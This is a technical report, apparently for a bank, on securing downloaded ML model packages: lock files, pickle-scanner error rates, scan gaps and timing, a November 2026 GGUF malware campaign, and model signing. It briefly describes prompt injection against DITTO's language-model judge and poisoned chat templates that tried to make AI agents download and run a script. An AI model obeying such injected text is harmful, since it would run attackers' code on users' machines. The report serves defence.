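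Lock files remove most of the disagreement between tools. Zhou and colleagues ran Syft and Trivy on 65 Python lock files with 1,997 dependencies, and the two tools produced identical and complete lists. The researchers checked those lists against the lock files themselves, so the result shows that the tools can read a lock file but not whether the listed packages were installed.

Many projects don't have a lock file, and creating one later can be difficult. Zhou and colleagues tried to generate lock files for 220 Python projects with the packaging tool Poetry and succeeded for 42 (19%). They attribute the failures to the variety of Python's packaging systems and suggest using other tools, such as uv or pip-tools, on the remaining projects.

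Attackers can also exploit the differences between tools. According to pip's documentation, the full syntax of a requirements file is meant only for pip, but inventory tools read the file with their own, simpler parsers. Yu and colleagues showed that an author can write an entry that pip installs and the inventory tools silently skip. The bank can avoid this by taking its inventory from what pip resolves instead of from the author's file.

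### Known vulnerabilities in language models' manifests

Liu and colleagues found dependency manifests for 33 of their 52 language models, and 25 of these (75.8%) allowed at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Among exact version pins, 19.8% had a known vulnerability, compared with 28.5% of version ranges. The figure for ranges probably overstates the danger, because the researchers counted a range if any version in it was vulnerable, and pip would often install a newer, corrected one. An exact pin keeps a vulnerable version in place until somebody edits the file.

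Few of the projects appeared to be dealing with the problem, as only nine of the 52 had accepted a code change related to a vulnerability. The study covered GitHub and didn't systematically include Hugging Face, so the proportions may differ for the packages that a bank downloads from a model hub.

### Which products check the manifest in a model package

Most model scanners don't check the libraries, which are left to other tools. Chhabria lists ModelAudit as the only one of four free scanners that can produce an SBOM. The bank should test whether that SBOM includes the libraries in the manifest.

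Databricks' documentation describes how MLflow records a model's dependencies, warns users if their environment doesn't match them, and retrieves the manifest so users can install the libraries. The documentation doesn't describe a security check at any of these steps.

| Product | What it does with the manifest | What the bank still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Skips it | A dependency scanner |
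| ModelAudit | Checks the text file's size and type; can produce an SBOM | A test of what the SBOM includes, and probably a dependency scanner |
| MLflow on Databricks | Records it, compares it with the current environment, helps users install from it | A dependency scanner or a repository proxy |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Does not list plain text or YAML among its supported model formats | A dependency scanner |
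| JFrog Xray and Curation | Scan models' binary files; check libraries separately when pip requests them | A rule that sends pip's requests through Artifactory |

In the last case, nobody has to read the manifest inside the model package. When the serving platform requests scikit-learn from Artifactory, Curation handles it like any other request for a Python library. JFrog's *How to Block Malicious or Vulnerable Packages from Entering the Repository* describes conditions that block a package if it is known malware, has a particular vulnerability, or has any vulnerability above a chosen severity score.

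### Resolving dependencies through the proxy

The bank can combine these methods by treating the author's manifest as a list of requests and producing its own lock file:

1. A program extracts the library names and version limits from the manifest. It discards index options and direct addresses, and an engineer decides whether the model needs anything that the program discarded.
2. An isolated machine with the same operating system and Python version as the server resolves the dependencies through the bank's repository proxy. Yu and colleagues recommend a simulated installation for this step. The machine should refuse source packages, since even preparing one for installation can run its code.
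3. The bank saves the result as a lock file with hashes and looks up every entry in vulnerability and malware databases.
4. An engineer compares the imports in the loader code with the lock file and investigates any library that is missing.
5. The bank puts the approved lock file in place of the author's manifest and stores it with the model version.

The deployment script then installs only from the approved file, here called `approved.txt`. `BANK_PROXY` holds the address of the bank's proxy:

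```
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    --index-url "$BANK_PROXY" -r approved.txt
```

With this policy, the malicious release in the earlier example could reach the bank only if it was already available when the bank created the lock file. A waiting period for new releases would reduce that risk further.

The policy fails if any installation bypasses the proxy. A managed serving platform may install libraries from its own default index, so the bank has to change that setting and block direct access to public indexes. Conda channels need their own proxy. Blocking outside connections also stops loader code from downloading a library while the model is running, but the proxy has no control over a library that the author copied into the package.

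Some research libraries are available only as source packages. The bank can build these once on an isolated machine and store the resulting wheels on its own index. This protects the servers from the build process, but the library's code still runs when the model imports it.

Older models are harder to accommodate. A pickled scikit-learn model may load correctly only with the scikit-learn version that created it, and the proxy may block that version because of a vulnerability. The bank then has to test the model with a newer version, convert it to another format, or run it in isolation. JFrog lets administrators relax a vulnerability rule when no corrected version exists. That setting wouldn't help if a corrected version exists but the model can't use it, so the data scientist would have to request a waiver.

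## How often scanners are wrong

Before the bank lets a scanner block models, it needs to know how many harmless models the scanner will block and how many dangerous ones it will miss. Published error rates differ widely, even for the same scanner on the same files, because researchers disagree about what makes a model malicious and how to count files that a scanner fails to read.

### Which mistake is worse

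Protect AI designs its commercial scanner, Guardian, mainly to avoid missing attacks. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), Guardian treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe whatever the author intended, because an attacker can disguise harmful code as an ordinary framework extension.

This caution causes problems for people who publish harmless models. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a publisher from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, asked how to contest an "unsafe" warning on a model that rates the severity of software vulnerabilities. The publisher was fairly sure the warning was wrong. The person who replied didn't know the procedure and suggested Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning.

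JFrog argues that false alarms also weaken the defence against real attacks. In March 2025, it counted more than 28,000 Hugging Face models labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and said that users ignore the label as a result. JFrog sells a competing scanner and gives no data on users' behaviour, but the argument is plausible.

JFrog nevertheless considers missed attacks the bigger concern, because the victims don't know they were attacked. Its real disagreement with Protect AI is about whether a warning on every model that runs code helps people avoid the few that are malicious.

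### PickleBall's 336 models

In 2025, *PickleBall* introduced a set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle-based models to evaluate its loader, which permits only the functions that a given library's models need. Two later studies have reused the set.

To find harmless models, the researchers reviewed 400 of the most downloaded pickle models on Hugging Face and identified 16 suitable libraries that load them. For those libraries, they then collected models that had at least 100 downloads a month. They could not be certain that every model was harmless, but they checked scanner results and investigated any unexpected functions that restricted loaders reported.

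Two earlier research scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two models. Choosing models this way probably makes scanners look better than they are, because it leaves out real attacks that neither scanner detected. *PickleBall* and *DITTO* report that researchers have built harmful files that get past current denylists.

Ali and Case tested more tools on the same collection in 2026. The table combines their results with the original ones:

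| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| Picklescan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52%) | 0 |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |

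ModelTracer (the earlier system by Casey and colleagues) and ModelShield both run a model and record what it does. The last two tools in the table are restricted loaders, so their false positives are harmless models that failed to load or run. *PickleBall* states in one passage that ModelScan had no false positives, but its results table lists 16. Ali and Case also found 16, and they attribute all of them to ModelScan's ban on `getattr`, which harmless models often use.

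A false-positive rate measured on this collection depends heavily on which libraries the collection includes. YOLO image-recognition models make up 63 of the 252 harmless models and 44 of the 51 that PickleBall rejected. Without them, PickleBall's false-positive rate would fall from 20% to about 4%. A bank that uses only text models might therefore see a rate far below 20%, while a company that analyses video might see a higher one.

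The malicious half of the collection has a different problem. Ali and Case investigated the 37 malicious models that ModelShield missed:

- 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of these only printed text.
- Nine could not run properly on the test machine, because five needed libraries that it lacked and four were for Windows.
- Four failed because of programming errors or missing files.
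- One contained no malicious code at all.

ModelShield caught the five models with missing libraries after the researchers installed those libraries. By ModelShield's standard, at most 56 of the 84 "malicious" models would do any harm. Many of the others look like demonstrations that a model can run code. If the bank wants to refuse every model that runs code, a scanner that passes a file that only prints a message has missed a detection. If the bank only wants to stop attacks, a warning about that file is a false alarm.

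### DITTO and the way a framework loads a file

*DITTO*, published in October 2026, tests scanners on a larger collection, PickleBench, with 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The researchers took models from four sources:

- All 336 models from PickleBall's collection. After inspecting one of the malicious models and running it in a sandbox, the researchers reclassified it as harmless. Ali and Case also found that this model had the wrong label.
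- 685 pickle-based models from popular Hugging Face repositories for which the site had no valid scan result.
- 21 models from the same group of repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".
- Nine attacks that researchers had built to expose gaps in scanners.

The researchers listed the pickle instructions in all 706 models from the second and third sources and found nothing malicious, so all 21 "unsafe" labels were false positives. Each of these models came from a repository with more than 1,000 downloads a month, where a real attack might not last long. The labels may be more accurate for obscure models.

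| Scanner | Models scanned | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

DITTO scanned every file because it opens them with the machine-learning framework's own loading function. Most scanners use their own code to find the pickles inside a model file, and this code can differ from the framework's. The framework may then load a pickle that the scanner never examined. DITTO takes over just before Python would execute a pickle, then works through the instructions without carrying out any risky imports or calls.

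DITTO therefore examines the pickles that would run on the user's machine, provided it uses the right loading function. By default, it chooses the function by file extension. That choice can be wrong, but the user can specify another function. None of the other three scanners could scan seven of the attacks in PickleBench, because researchers had packaged them in ways those scanners did not handle.

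DITTO also records how the pickle uses each unfamiliar function and has a language model judge whether that use is normal when rebuilding a model. DITTO can therefore accept a YOLO model that uses `getattr` to fetch one of its own methods, although the other three scanners flag it.

The error rates in the table leave out files that a scanner failed to read. This matters most for ModelScan, which gave no verdict on 218 of the 1,051 models. From the published rates, 209 of these were harmless and nine were malicious, so ModelScan's practical error rates depend on what the bank does with such files:

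| Bank's rule for a missing verdict | Harmless models stopped | Malicious models admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the model | 37 of 959 (4%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Hold the model | 246 of 959 (26%) | 7 of 92 (8%) |

Holding the unread files cuts admitted attacks by more than half but stops more than six times as many harmless models. The difference would probably be smaller for ordinary downloads, because Hugging Face had also failed to scan most of PickleBench's harmless models.

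The two studies' results differ widely for some scanners. The rates in *DITTO* imply that picklescan flagged nearly 100 of the harmless models from PickleBall's collection, whereas Ali and Case counted 16. *DITTO* evidently counts picklescan's "suspicious" verdicts as detections, and Ali and Case probably don't. A bank that blocks every model picklescan marks "suspicious" should expect a false alarm rate closer to the one in *DITTO*.

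The results for Fickling are even harder to reconcile. It missed only about one of the malicious models it scanned in *DITTO*, but it caught just two of 84 in Ali and Case's test. Ali and Case say it crashed on some files and could not open PyTorch's archives. The studies may have used different versions or run the tool differently, so the bank should test the exact version and settings it plans to use.

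DITTO's own results depend on the language model that makes the final judgement. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO produced 20 false positives over three runs. In seven of them, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning, and in the other 13 it had too little context to be confident. The researchers also tried two replacements:

| Language model | False positives, of 959 | Missed malicious models, of 92 |
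|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (average) | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 |

The 24 models that DITTO missed with GPT-4.1-nano were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message, so part of the difference again comes from how "malicious" is defined. A company that uses DITTO should repeat its tests whenever it changes the language model.

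An attacker could also include text in a pickle that tells the language model to ignore warnings. DITTO still detected the attack in a preliminary test of this, but that is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who keeps trying. DITTO's developers also chose and labelled much of the test collection, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

### Vendors' own measurements

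JFrog's best-known accuracy figure, more than 96%, is the vendor's own measurement, and the company uses it for two different claims. In one article, JFrog reports that it analysed all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and found that more than 96% were false positives. The same article and a JFrog press release also state that the company's scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce.

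Suppose Hugging Face had marked 1,000 models as unsafe. Under the first claim, about 960 would be harmless. Under the second, JFrog's scanner would clear 96% of those 960, leaving about 38 false alarms. JFrog describes the group of models it analysed but doesn't state how many there were. It also doesn't state how many harmless models Hugging Face had correctly passed, which is needed to calculate a false-positive rate.

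The first claim is consistent with independent evidence, since all 21 "unsafe" models in *DITTO* were harmless. The second is harder to check without the list of models and JFrog's verdict on each.

JFrog also reports that it found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified. If JFrog's judgements are correct, the other scanners missed some attacks, but the figure doesn't show how many JFrog missed. JFrog also defines threats broadly. One of its examples of a missed attack is a model that opens the Windows calculator. Other scanners had marked the model only as suspicious, but JFrog argues that an attacker could easily replace the calculator with malware.

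Protect AI, also a vendor, reports how much it scanned and flagged but gives no error rate. By April 2025 it had reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, an average of nearly seven per model, so the issue count is a poor measure of how many models are dangerous.

Protect AI flagged 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the 1.41 million repositories it scanned if each model was a separate repository. MalHug, which looked for malicious behaviour, found it in 91 of 705,991 model repositories (0.013%). At that rate, the repositories that Protect AI scanned would include about 180 malicious ones. MalHug could have missed some, but the gap suggests that most of the models Protect AI flagged could run code and were not attacks. Warnings about those models are correct under Protect AI's policy, but a user who takes "unsafe" to mean "malicious" would consider them wrong.

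### Why most alerts can be false

A scanner with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of Hugging Face's public model repositories on November 26, 2026, which found five malicious repositories among 226,310 that held GGUF files.

Suppose that a scanner caught all five but also flagged 1% of the other 226,305. It would raise about 2,263 false alarms, and only five of its 2,268 alerts would be correct. The general formula is:

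share of alerts that are correct = *d* × *m* / (*d* × *m* + *f* × *h*)

Here *m* and *h* are the numbers of malicious and harmless repositories, *d* is the share of malicious ones that the scanner detects, and *f* is its false-positive rate. With perfect detection, the results are:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
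| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.0022% | 5 | 50% |

These error rates are illustrative and don't describe a particular scanner. The scan found five malicious repositories but may have missed others. If there were 50, a scanner that caught them all and had a false-positive rate of 1% would be correct in about 2% of its alerts.

About 93% of DITTO's alerts were correct on PickleBench, where about 9% of the models are malicious. Malicious repositories are much rarer in the GGUF set, so a scanner with the same 0.7% false-positive rate would be right in only about 0.3% of its alerts there, even if it caught all five malicious repositories.

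Small test collections also can't be used to tell a good false-positive rate from an excellent one. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless models has about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 252 harmless models in PickleBall's collection. ModelTracer flagged none of them, although 84% of its alerts in an earlier study were false.

In a more realistic test, Ali and Case ran ModelScan, picklescan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 models from public hubs. Of the 565 models that at least one scanner flagged, the researchers confirmed by hand that eight, or about 1.4%, were malicious. Combining scanners this way catches more attacks but also adds up their false alarms, as does Hugging Face's rule of showing the most severe result.

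ModelShield caught five of the eight known malicious models. Two of the models it missed crashed the loading software before their malicious code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. The researchers did not check the models that all four static scanners had passed, so the sample may have contained more than eight malicious models.

False alerts are also a problem for public package registries. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022) concludes that even a scanner that caught all malware would produce mostly false alerts on PyPI if its false-positive rate were 0.1%. The paper sets an ideal limit of 0.001% for checks after publication and a lower one for checks that block publication.

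A company can accept a much higher false-positive rate than a public registry because it examines fewer packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes two 37-day trials of the same detector with different settings. For PyPI, the researchers set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. The detector examined 91,949 packages and averaged 2.48 malicious packages and about two false positives a day. For a multinational software company that used 1,596 packages, they set the rate at 10%, and the security team had an average of 1.24 false positives a day to review.

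If the bank downloads 200 models a year, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about two false alarms in that time, and one with a 25% rate would produce about one a week. Either workload is manageable, but a reviewer who sees only false alarms for several years may start to approve models without reading the reports.

Alerts that are almost always wrong can still be worth reviewing. Suppose each review costs $100, 0.2% of alerts are correct, and reviewers recognise every real attack. The bank would spend about $50,000 on reviews for each attack it stopped, probably much less than a serious theft of customer data would cost. Most flagged models are harmless, which is a reason to hold them for review rather than reject them permanently.

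The share of malicious repositories on a hub is a poor estimate of the bank's risk because attackers try to draw people to their models. The fake OpenAI repository, for example, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The five GGUF repositories had a total of 2,428 downloads by November 27, according to Düzgün. A bank that uses only well-known publishers would probably encounter fewer attacks than one whose staff try whatever is popular that week.

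### Why tests of pickles say little about whole packages

Every model in PickleBall's collection and in PickleBench is a pickle-based file. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on this format because it is common and attackers often use it. All 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face used pickle or a format that can contain it. But their system starts from model files and would probably have missed attacks that were only in Python source.

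Pickles are also easier to label than whole packages. A researcher can list a pickle's instructions and often decide within minutes whether it is harmful. To label a whole package, the researcher would also have to read the loader code and work out which files the configuration makes the library import and which dependencies the installer would choose. Those dependencies can change after the researcher has labelled the package.

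A pickle separated from its package can be impossible to judge. Two of the malicious samples in PickleBall's collection failed to run because they refer to Python files that are not included with them, so Ali and Case could not observe what those files would have done. In a real package, the files might contain the entire attack.

If the complaint classifier were in a test collection, the collection would include only its `python_model.pkl`, labeled "harmless". A scanner that passed that file would get a perfect score, even if there was an attack in `text_cleaning.py` or in a library listed in `requirements.txt`.

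Some recent attacks use no pickles, so a scanner's detection rate on PickleBench does not show whether it would have found them. For example, ThreatRoundup describes a November 2026 campaign whose second repository had malicious Python modules but no weights or pickles.

A better test would use complete packages, including some with malicious loader code or dependencies and some with harmless code that resembles an attack. It would record the date and the installed version of every library, and count files the scanner did not read separately from files it passed. It would also separate packages that merely run code from those that do harm, so companies with different policies could calculate their own error rates.

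The bank could run a small version of this test on the packages it approved in the past year to see how often the scanner blocks models the bank needs and which files it skips. The bank probably has no confirmed malicious packages, so it couldn't estimate a false-negative rate this way. But it could add a few harmless test packages, such as one whose loader code sends a dummy complaint to a server the bank controls, and check whether any of its tools report the connection.

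## Which files a scan misses and how long its verdict lasts

A scanner's verdict covers only the bytes it read, using the scanner version and rules in place at the time. Even when the scanner is accurate, the bank can draw the wrong conclusion if it applies the verdict to files the scanner never read or to a package that has changed since the scan.

A useful scan record therefore includes more than "pass" or "fail". For each Prisma AIRS scan, Palo Alto Networks records the number of files scanned and skipped, the scanner's version, the start time, the formats found and the number of rules enabled. If the bank has since enabled two more rules, the lower count in an old record shows that the earlier scan applied fewer checks. The count would stay the same if an administrator swapped one rule for another, so the bank should also save the list of enabled rules.

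### Five results that a policy should keep apart

A file that has no warning can be in any of five states:

| Status | What it means | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The scanner read the file and none of its rules matched | Admit the file, and scan it again when the rules change |
| Not supported | The scanner cannot read this format | Use another tool or a human reviewer |
| Too large | The file exceeds the scanner's size limit | Use a scanner with a higher limit |
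| Failed | The scan started but did not finish | Try again, and send the file to a reviewer if it keeps failing |
| Not yet scanned | The file is waiting for its first scan | Hold the package until the result arrives |

Suppose the bank wants a language model whose package contains one file in each state. The tokenizer settings are clean, the scanner doesn't support the Python loader, the 12 GB weights file is over Defender's size limit, the scanner crashed on a small pickle file, and the author uploaded a new configuration file ten minutes ago.

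A policy that blocks only malicious files would admit the whole package, because the scanner has not found any of the five to be malicious. A pipeline makes the same mistake when it treats ModelScan's exit code for "no supported files" as a pass. A policy that admits only clean files would block the package, which is safer, but if the error message is only "not clean", the data scientist can't tell whether to wait, try again or ask somebody to read the loader. Automatic retries would clear the configuration file within minutes, and perhaps the pickle, but the loader and the weights would remain unexamined. The bank should hold the package and report the status of each file, so that each one goes to a person or tool that can examine it.

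Size limits affect the largest files, which are usually the weights. In the Hugging Face forum thread *ClamAV*, a user found that the antivirus program cannot scan files over 2 GB and asked how the site scans larger ones. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site scans only files below that size.

Software can also wrongly report an unexamined file as infected. The UK government's publishing platform uses ClamAV to check uploads, and according to its *asset-manager* documentation, a file over the scanning limits produces an "infected file" error. This keeps unexamined files out, but a security team that receives this error may spend hours looking for malware that nobody has detected.

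A proxy may deliver part of a large file before it has a verdict. Cisco's *Antivirus Scanner* describes a web proxy that scans up to 50 MB of a large file, starts sending the file to the user, and continues scanning in the background. If the proxy then finds malware, it cuts the connection. A user downloading a 5 GB model would start to receive data after the proxy had scanned at most 1% of the file. If the scan fails, the proxy blocks the download rather than treating the file as clean.

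Files waiting for a scan can be dangerous for longer than a few minutes. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) gives more detail on the malicious model that people downloaded 108 times in three days. When the researchers found it, each of the site's scanners either had returned "No issue" or still had the model in its queue.

### A dangerous model between two weekly scans

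Suppose the bank relies on a weekly scan of its registry, as Defender provides, and one scan finishes at 9:00 on Monday. The data scientist registers version 4 of the complaint classifier at 10:00 that morning and deploys it at 10:00 on Tuesday. The next scan, at 9:00 the following Monday, finds malicious code in version 4.

By then, version 4 has been in the registry for 167 hours and in service for 143. If the bank receives 2,000 complaints a day, the malicious code has had access to about 11,900. The exposure continues until somebody responds to the alert and takes the model out of service.

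This example is close to the worst case. If the bank registers models evenly through the week and always deploys them after the same delay, the average exposure before the first scan is:

average exposure = (*T* − *d*)² / (2 × *T*)

Here *T* is the time between scans and *d* is the delay before deployment, which must be no longer than *T*. With weekly scans and a one-day delay, the average is about 2.6 days, and six out of seven versions go into service before their first scan. With daily scans and the same delay, the average falls to zero because every version is scanned before deployment.

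These figures assume that the scanner can already recognise the attack. Suppose instead that the vendor adds the necessary rule at 10:00 on Thursday. The table compares the two cases, assuming that scans are instant, that the bank removes a flagged model at once, and that Thursday's is the only rule update that week:

| When the bank scans | Exposure if the scanner already knows the attack | Exposure if the rule arrives on Thursday |
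|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 143 hours | 143 hours |
| At registration only | None | No limit |
| Before each deployment only | None | Until somebody deploys the version again |
| On each rule update only | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Before deployment and on each rule update | None | 48 hours |

A scan at registration protects colleagues who load the model from the registry before anyone deploys it. A scan just before deployment uses newer rules and also covers changes to the stored files. Neither helps with a model that is already running when the vendor learns of an attack, so the bank also needs to rescan after rule updates. No scanning schedule can cover the 48 hours before the rule existed, when only other controls, such as blocking outbound connections, could limit the damage.

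Rescanning a modest collection is practical. Lan and colleagues measured a median time of 14.3 seconds for ModelScan, and at that rate 500 small files would take about two hours. Large models would take longer, but the bank can start with the versions in service. For public models, it can also consult a vendor's database. JFrog, for example, scans public models every few hours and continuously updates its list of malicious ones.

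The bank should not assume that a public hub rescans old files. Hugging Face's documentation page now lists only commits (saved changes) as a trigger for its malware scan. An earlier version of the same page also listed visits to a repository's page. A file that nobody changes could therefore keep a verdict based on old rules, unless Hugging Face runs scans that it doesn't document.

### The GGUF campaign of November 2026

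A November 2026 campaign on Hugging Face shows how an attacker can use the time between a first inspection and a later update. On November 22 and 24, an account called Mir2k uploaded two language models in GGUF format. Each file contained a hidden Windows program in a region that loading software ignores, so the models worked normally. Their chat templates were harmless at that point.

On November 26, the account replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin its answers with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker remote control of the computer. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the account changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart.

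A reviewer who checked the templates on November 25 would have found nothing wrong with them. A bank that had downloaded the models by then would have had the hidden program but not the instruction that made it dangerous. An automatic update the next day would have added that instruction.

Düzgün discovered the campaign in the November 26 scan, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It also found three repositories from a second account, whose templates tried to make AI agents download and run a script. By November 27, the two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the five repositories' 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

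Each template change was a commit, so it should have triggered a new scan, but antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files. File size may be part of the reason. One of the Mir2k models was based on a nine-billion-parameter model, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per parameter, well over ClamAV's limit. The templates were also hard to classify because they only added text to the conversation and did not themselves run code on the user's machine, and rescanning works only if the scanner has a suitable rule.

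All five repositories were still online on November 27, but by the time Faisal's article appeared the next day, Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy. The download count had reached 2,807 by then. On November 29, Cornelißen found that Ollama, another site for sharing models, still offered a file with the same checksum as one of the malicious files.

### How the loaded model can differ from the scanned one

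The Mir2k models changed while their repository names stayed the same. A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face without specifying a revision gets the latest files on the main branch, which the publisher can change at any time. If the bank scans the main branch on Monday and a server downloads it on Tuesday, the server may get different files from the ones the bank scanned.

Code can also fetch more content when it runs, as the loader in the fake OpenAI repository did. A package whose configuration refers to Python files in a second repository needs a fixed revision for that repository too. Libraries can also change if the manifest doesn't fix their versions.

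A verdict on a repository's current files may not apply to older copies still in use. A server that downloaded a model in March may still load it from a local cache in June, when a reviewer reads a verdict on the June files. Hugging Face tells owners that a repository will appear safe again once they remove a suspicious file, but this doesn't change the copies that users have already downloaded, and the earlier revision may still contain the file.

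### Tying a verdict to the package's contents

Hugging Face uses Git, a version-control system that calculates each commit's identifier from the repository's contents and history. If the bank requests a model by its full commit identifier, later changes to the main branch don't affect what it receives. Anyone who had requested an earlier revision this way would not have received the November 26 templates, but their files would still have contained the hidden program.

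A commit identifier describes the publisher's repository, but the bank may have removed a pickle or substituted its own loader code since downloading the package. It therefore needs a digest, a checksum over everything in its own copy. For the complaint classifier, a program could calculate one like this:

1. It lists every file in the package by its path and calculates each file's SHA-256 hash.
2. It sorts the list by path, so that the same files always produce the same list.
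3. It calculates the SHA-256 hash of the whole list, which becomes the package's digest.

If somebody edits one character of `text_cleaning.py`, that file's hash changes, which changes the list and therefore the digest. Adding, deleting or renaming a file also changes it. The bank can store the verdict under the digest:

```
package:      sha256:<package digest>
source:       <repository> at <full commit identifier>
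scanner:      <name, version and rules>
scanned at:   2026-12-01 10:00 UTC

python_model.pkl        clean
code/text_cleaning.py   not supported; reviewer approved
requirements.txt        not supported; dependency scan passed
MLmodel                 not supported; reviewer approved
```

Before loading the model, the deployment script recalculates the digest from the files on disk and looks for a record with the same value. If there is none, nobody has approved this exact package. If a later scan finds a problem, the bank can search for the digest to find every server with the same package, even if someone has renamed its folder. The hashes of individual files can be used to find a dangerous file inside a different package, which is how Cornelißen recognised the copy on Ollama.

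The digest covers only what is in the package. If the bank stores its approved lock file there, the digest also fixes the list of libraries, and the hashes in the lock file fix the libraries themselves. The digest cannot cover a file that the loader downloads from a website, so the bank has to block that download or put the file in the package beforehand.

Nesbitt explains in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) that a hash in a lock file can't establish whether the files were ever the right ones. A matching digest has the same limit, and it also doesn't show who made the files.

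### What a model signature proves

A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the model's files and their hashes, then signs the whole list. The list and signature go into a separate file, so the method works with any model format and doesn't alter the model.

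The signer can use a company's existing certificates, a simple pair of keys, or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate to someone who has logged in. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, the recipient checks that the signer is trusted under its policy, validates the signature, recalculates the hashes of the files on disk, and compares those hashes with the signed list. CoSAI recommends doing this as close to use as possible, ideally just before the model loads.

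Successful verification proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed the list and that the listed files haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the signer examined the code or is honest. If the Mir2k account had signed its models, both the original files and the changed ones could have had valid signatures. A thief can also sign as someone else. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) notes that a registry gives a release uploaded with a stolen token the same signature as a genuine release. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access.

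In *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, Pearcy (2025) cites SolarWinds, a software company whose signed updates contained a backdoor that went undetected for months, partly because the signature was valid. Pearcy's employer sells a scanner, but the example supports the argument that signed files still need inspection.

A signature also protects only the files on the list. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option in the signing tool that ignores unsigned files in the model's folder. This is convenient for harmless notes, but if the author signed only the weights, somebody could add or replace a Python file and verification would still pass. The bank should leave this option off for packages with loader code. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models make a narrower exception for two named items that Git uses for its own records.

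By late 2026, the best-documented users of the standard were large companies. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model hub Kaggle has tested automatically signing models at upload, using the identity of the uploader's account and recording each signature in a public log, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that verifies signatures in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. A bank that refused every unsigned public model would probably still lose access to many useful ones.

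The bank doesn't have to wait for publishers to sign packages, because it can sign them itself. An automated account would sign the complaint classifier only after every file had an acceptable status, and production servers would load only packages with that account's signature. A server could still apply other rules to a signed model. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example, and *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a Kubernetes system that refused a correctly signed model because of its licence.

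The bank's signature can remain valid after the verdict behind it is out of date. If the bank signs version 4 in March and a new rule flags it in June, the files still match the signature, so verification succeeds. The server therefore has to check the latest verdict for the package's digest as well as the signature, and the bank needs a way to stop copies that are already running.
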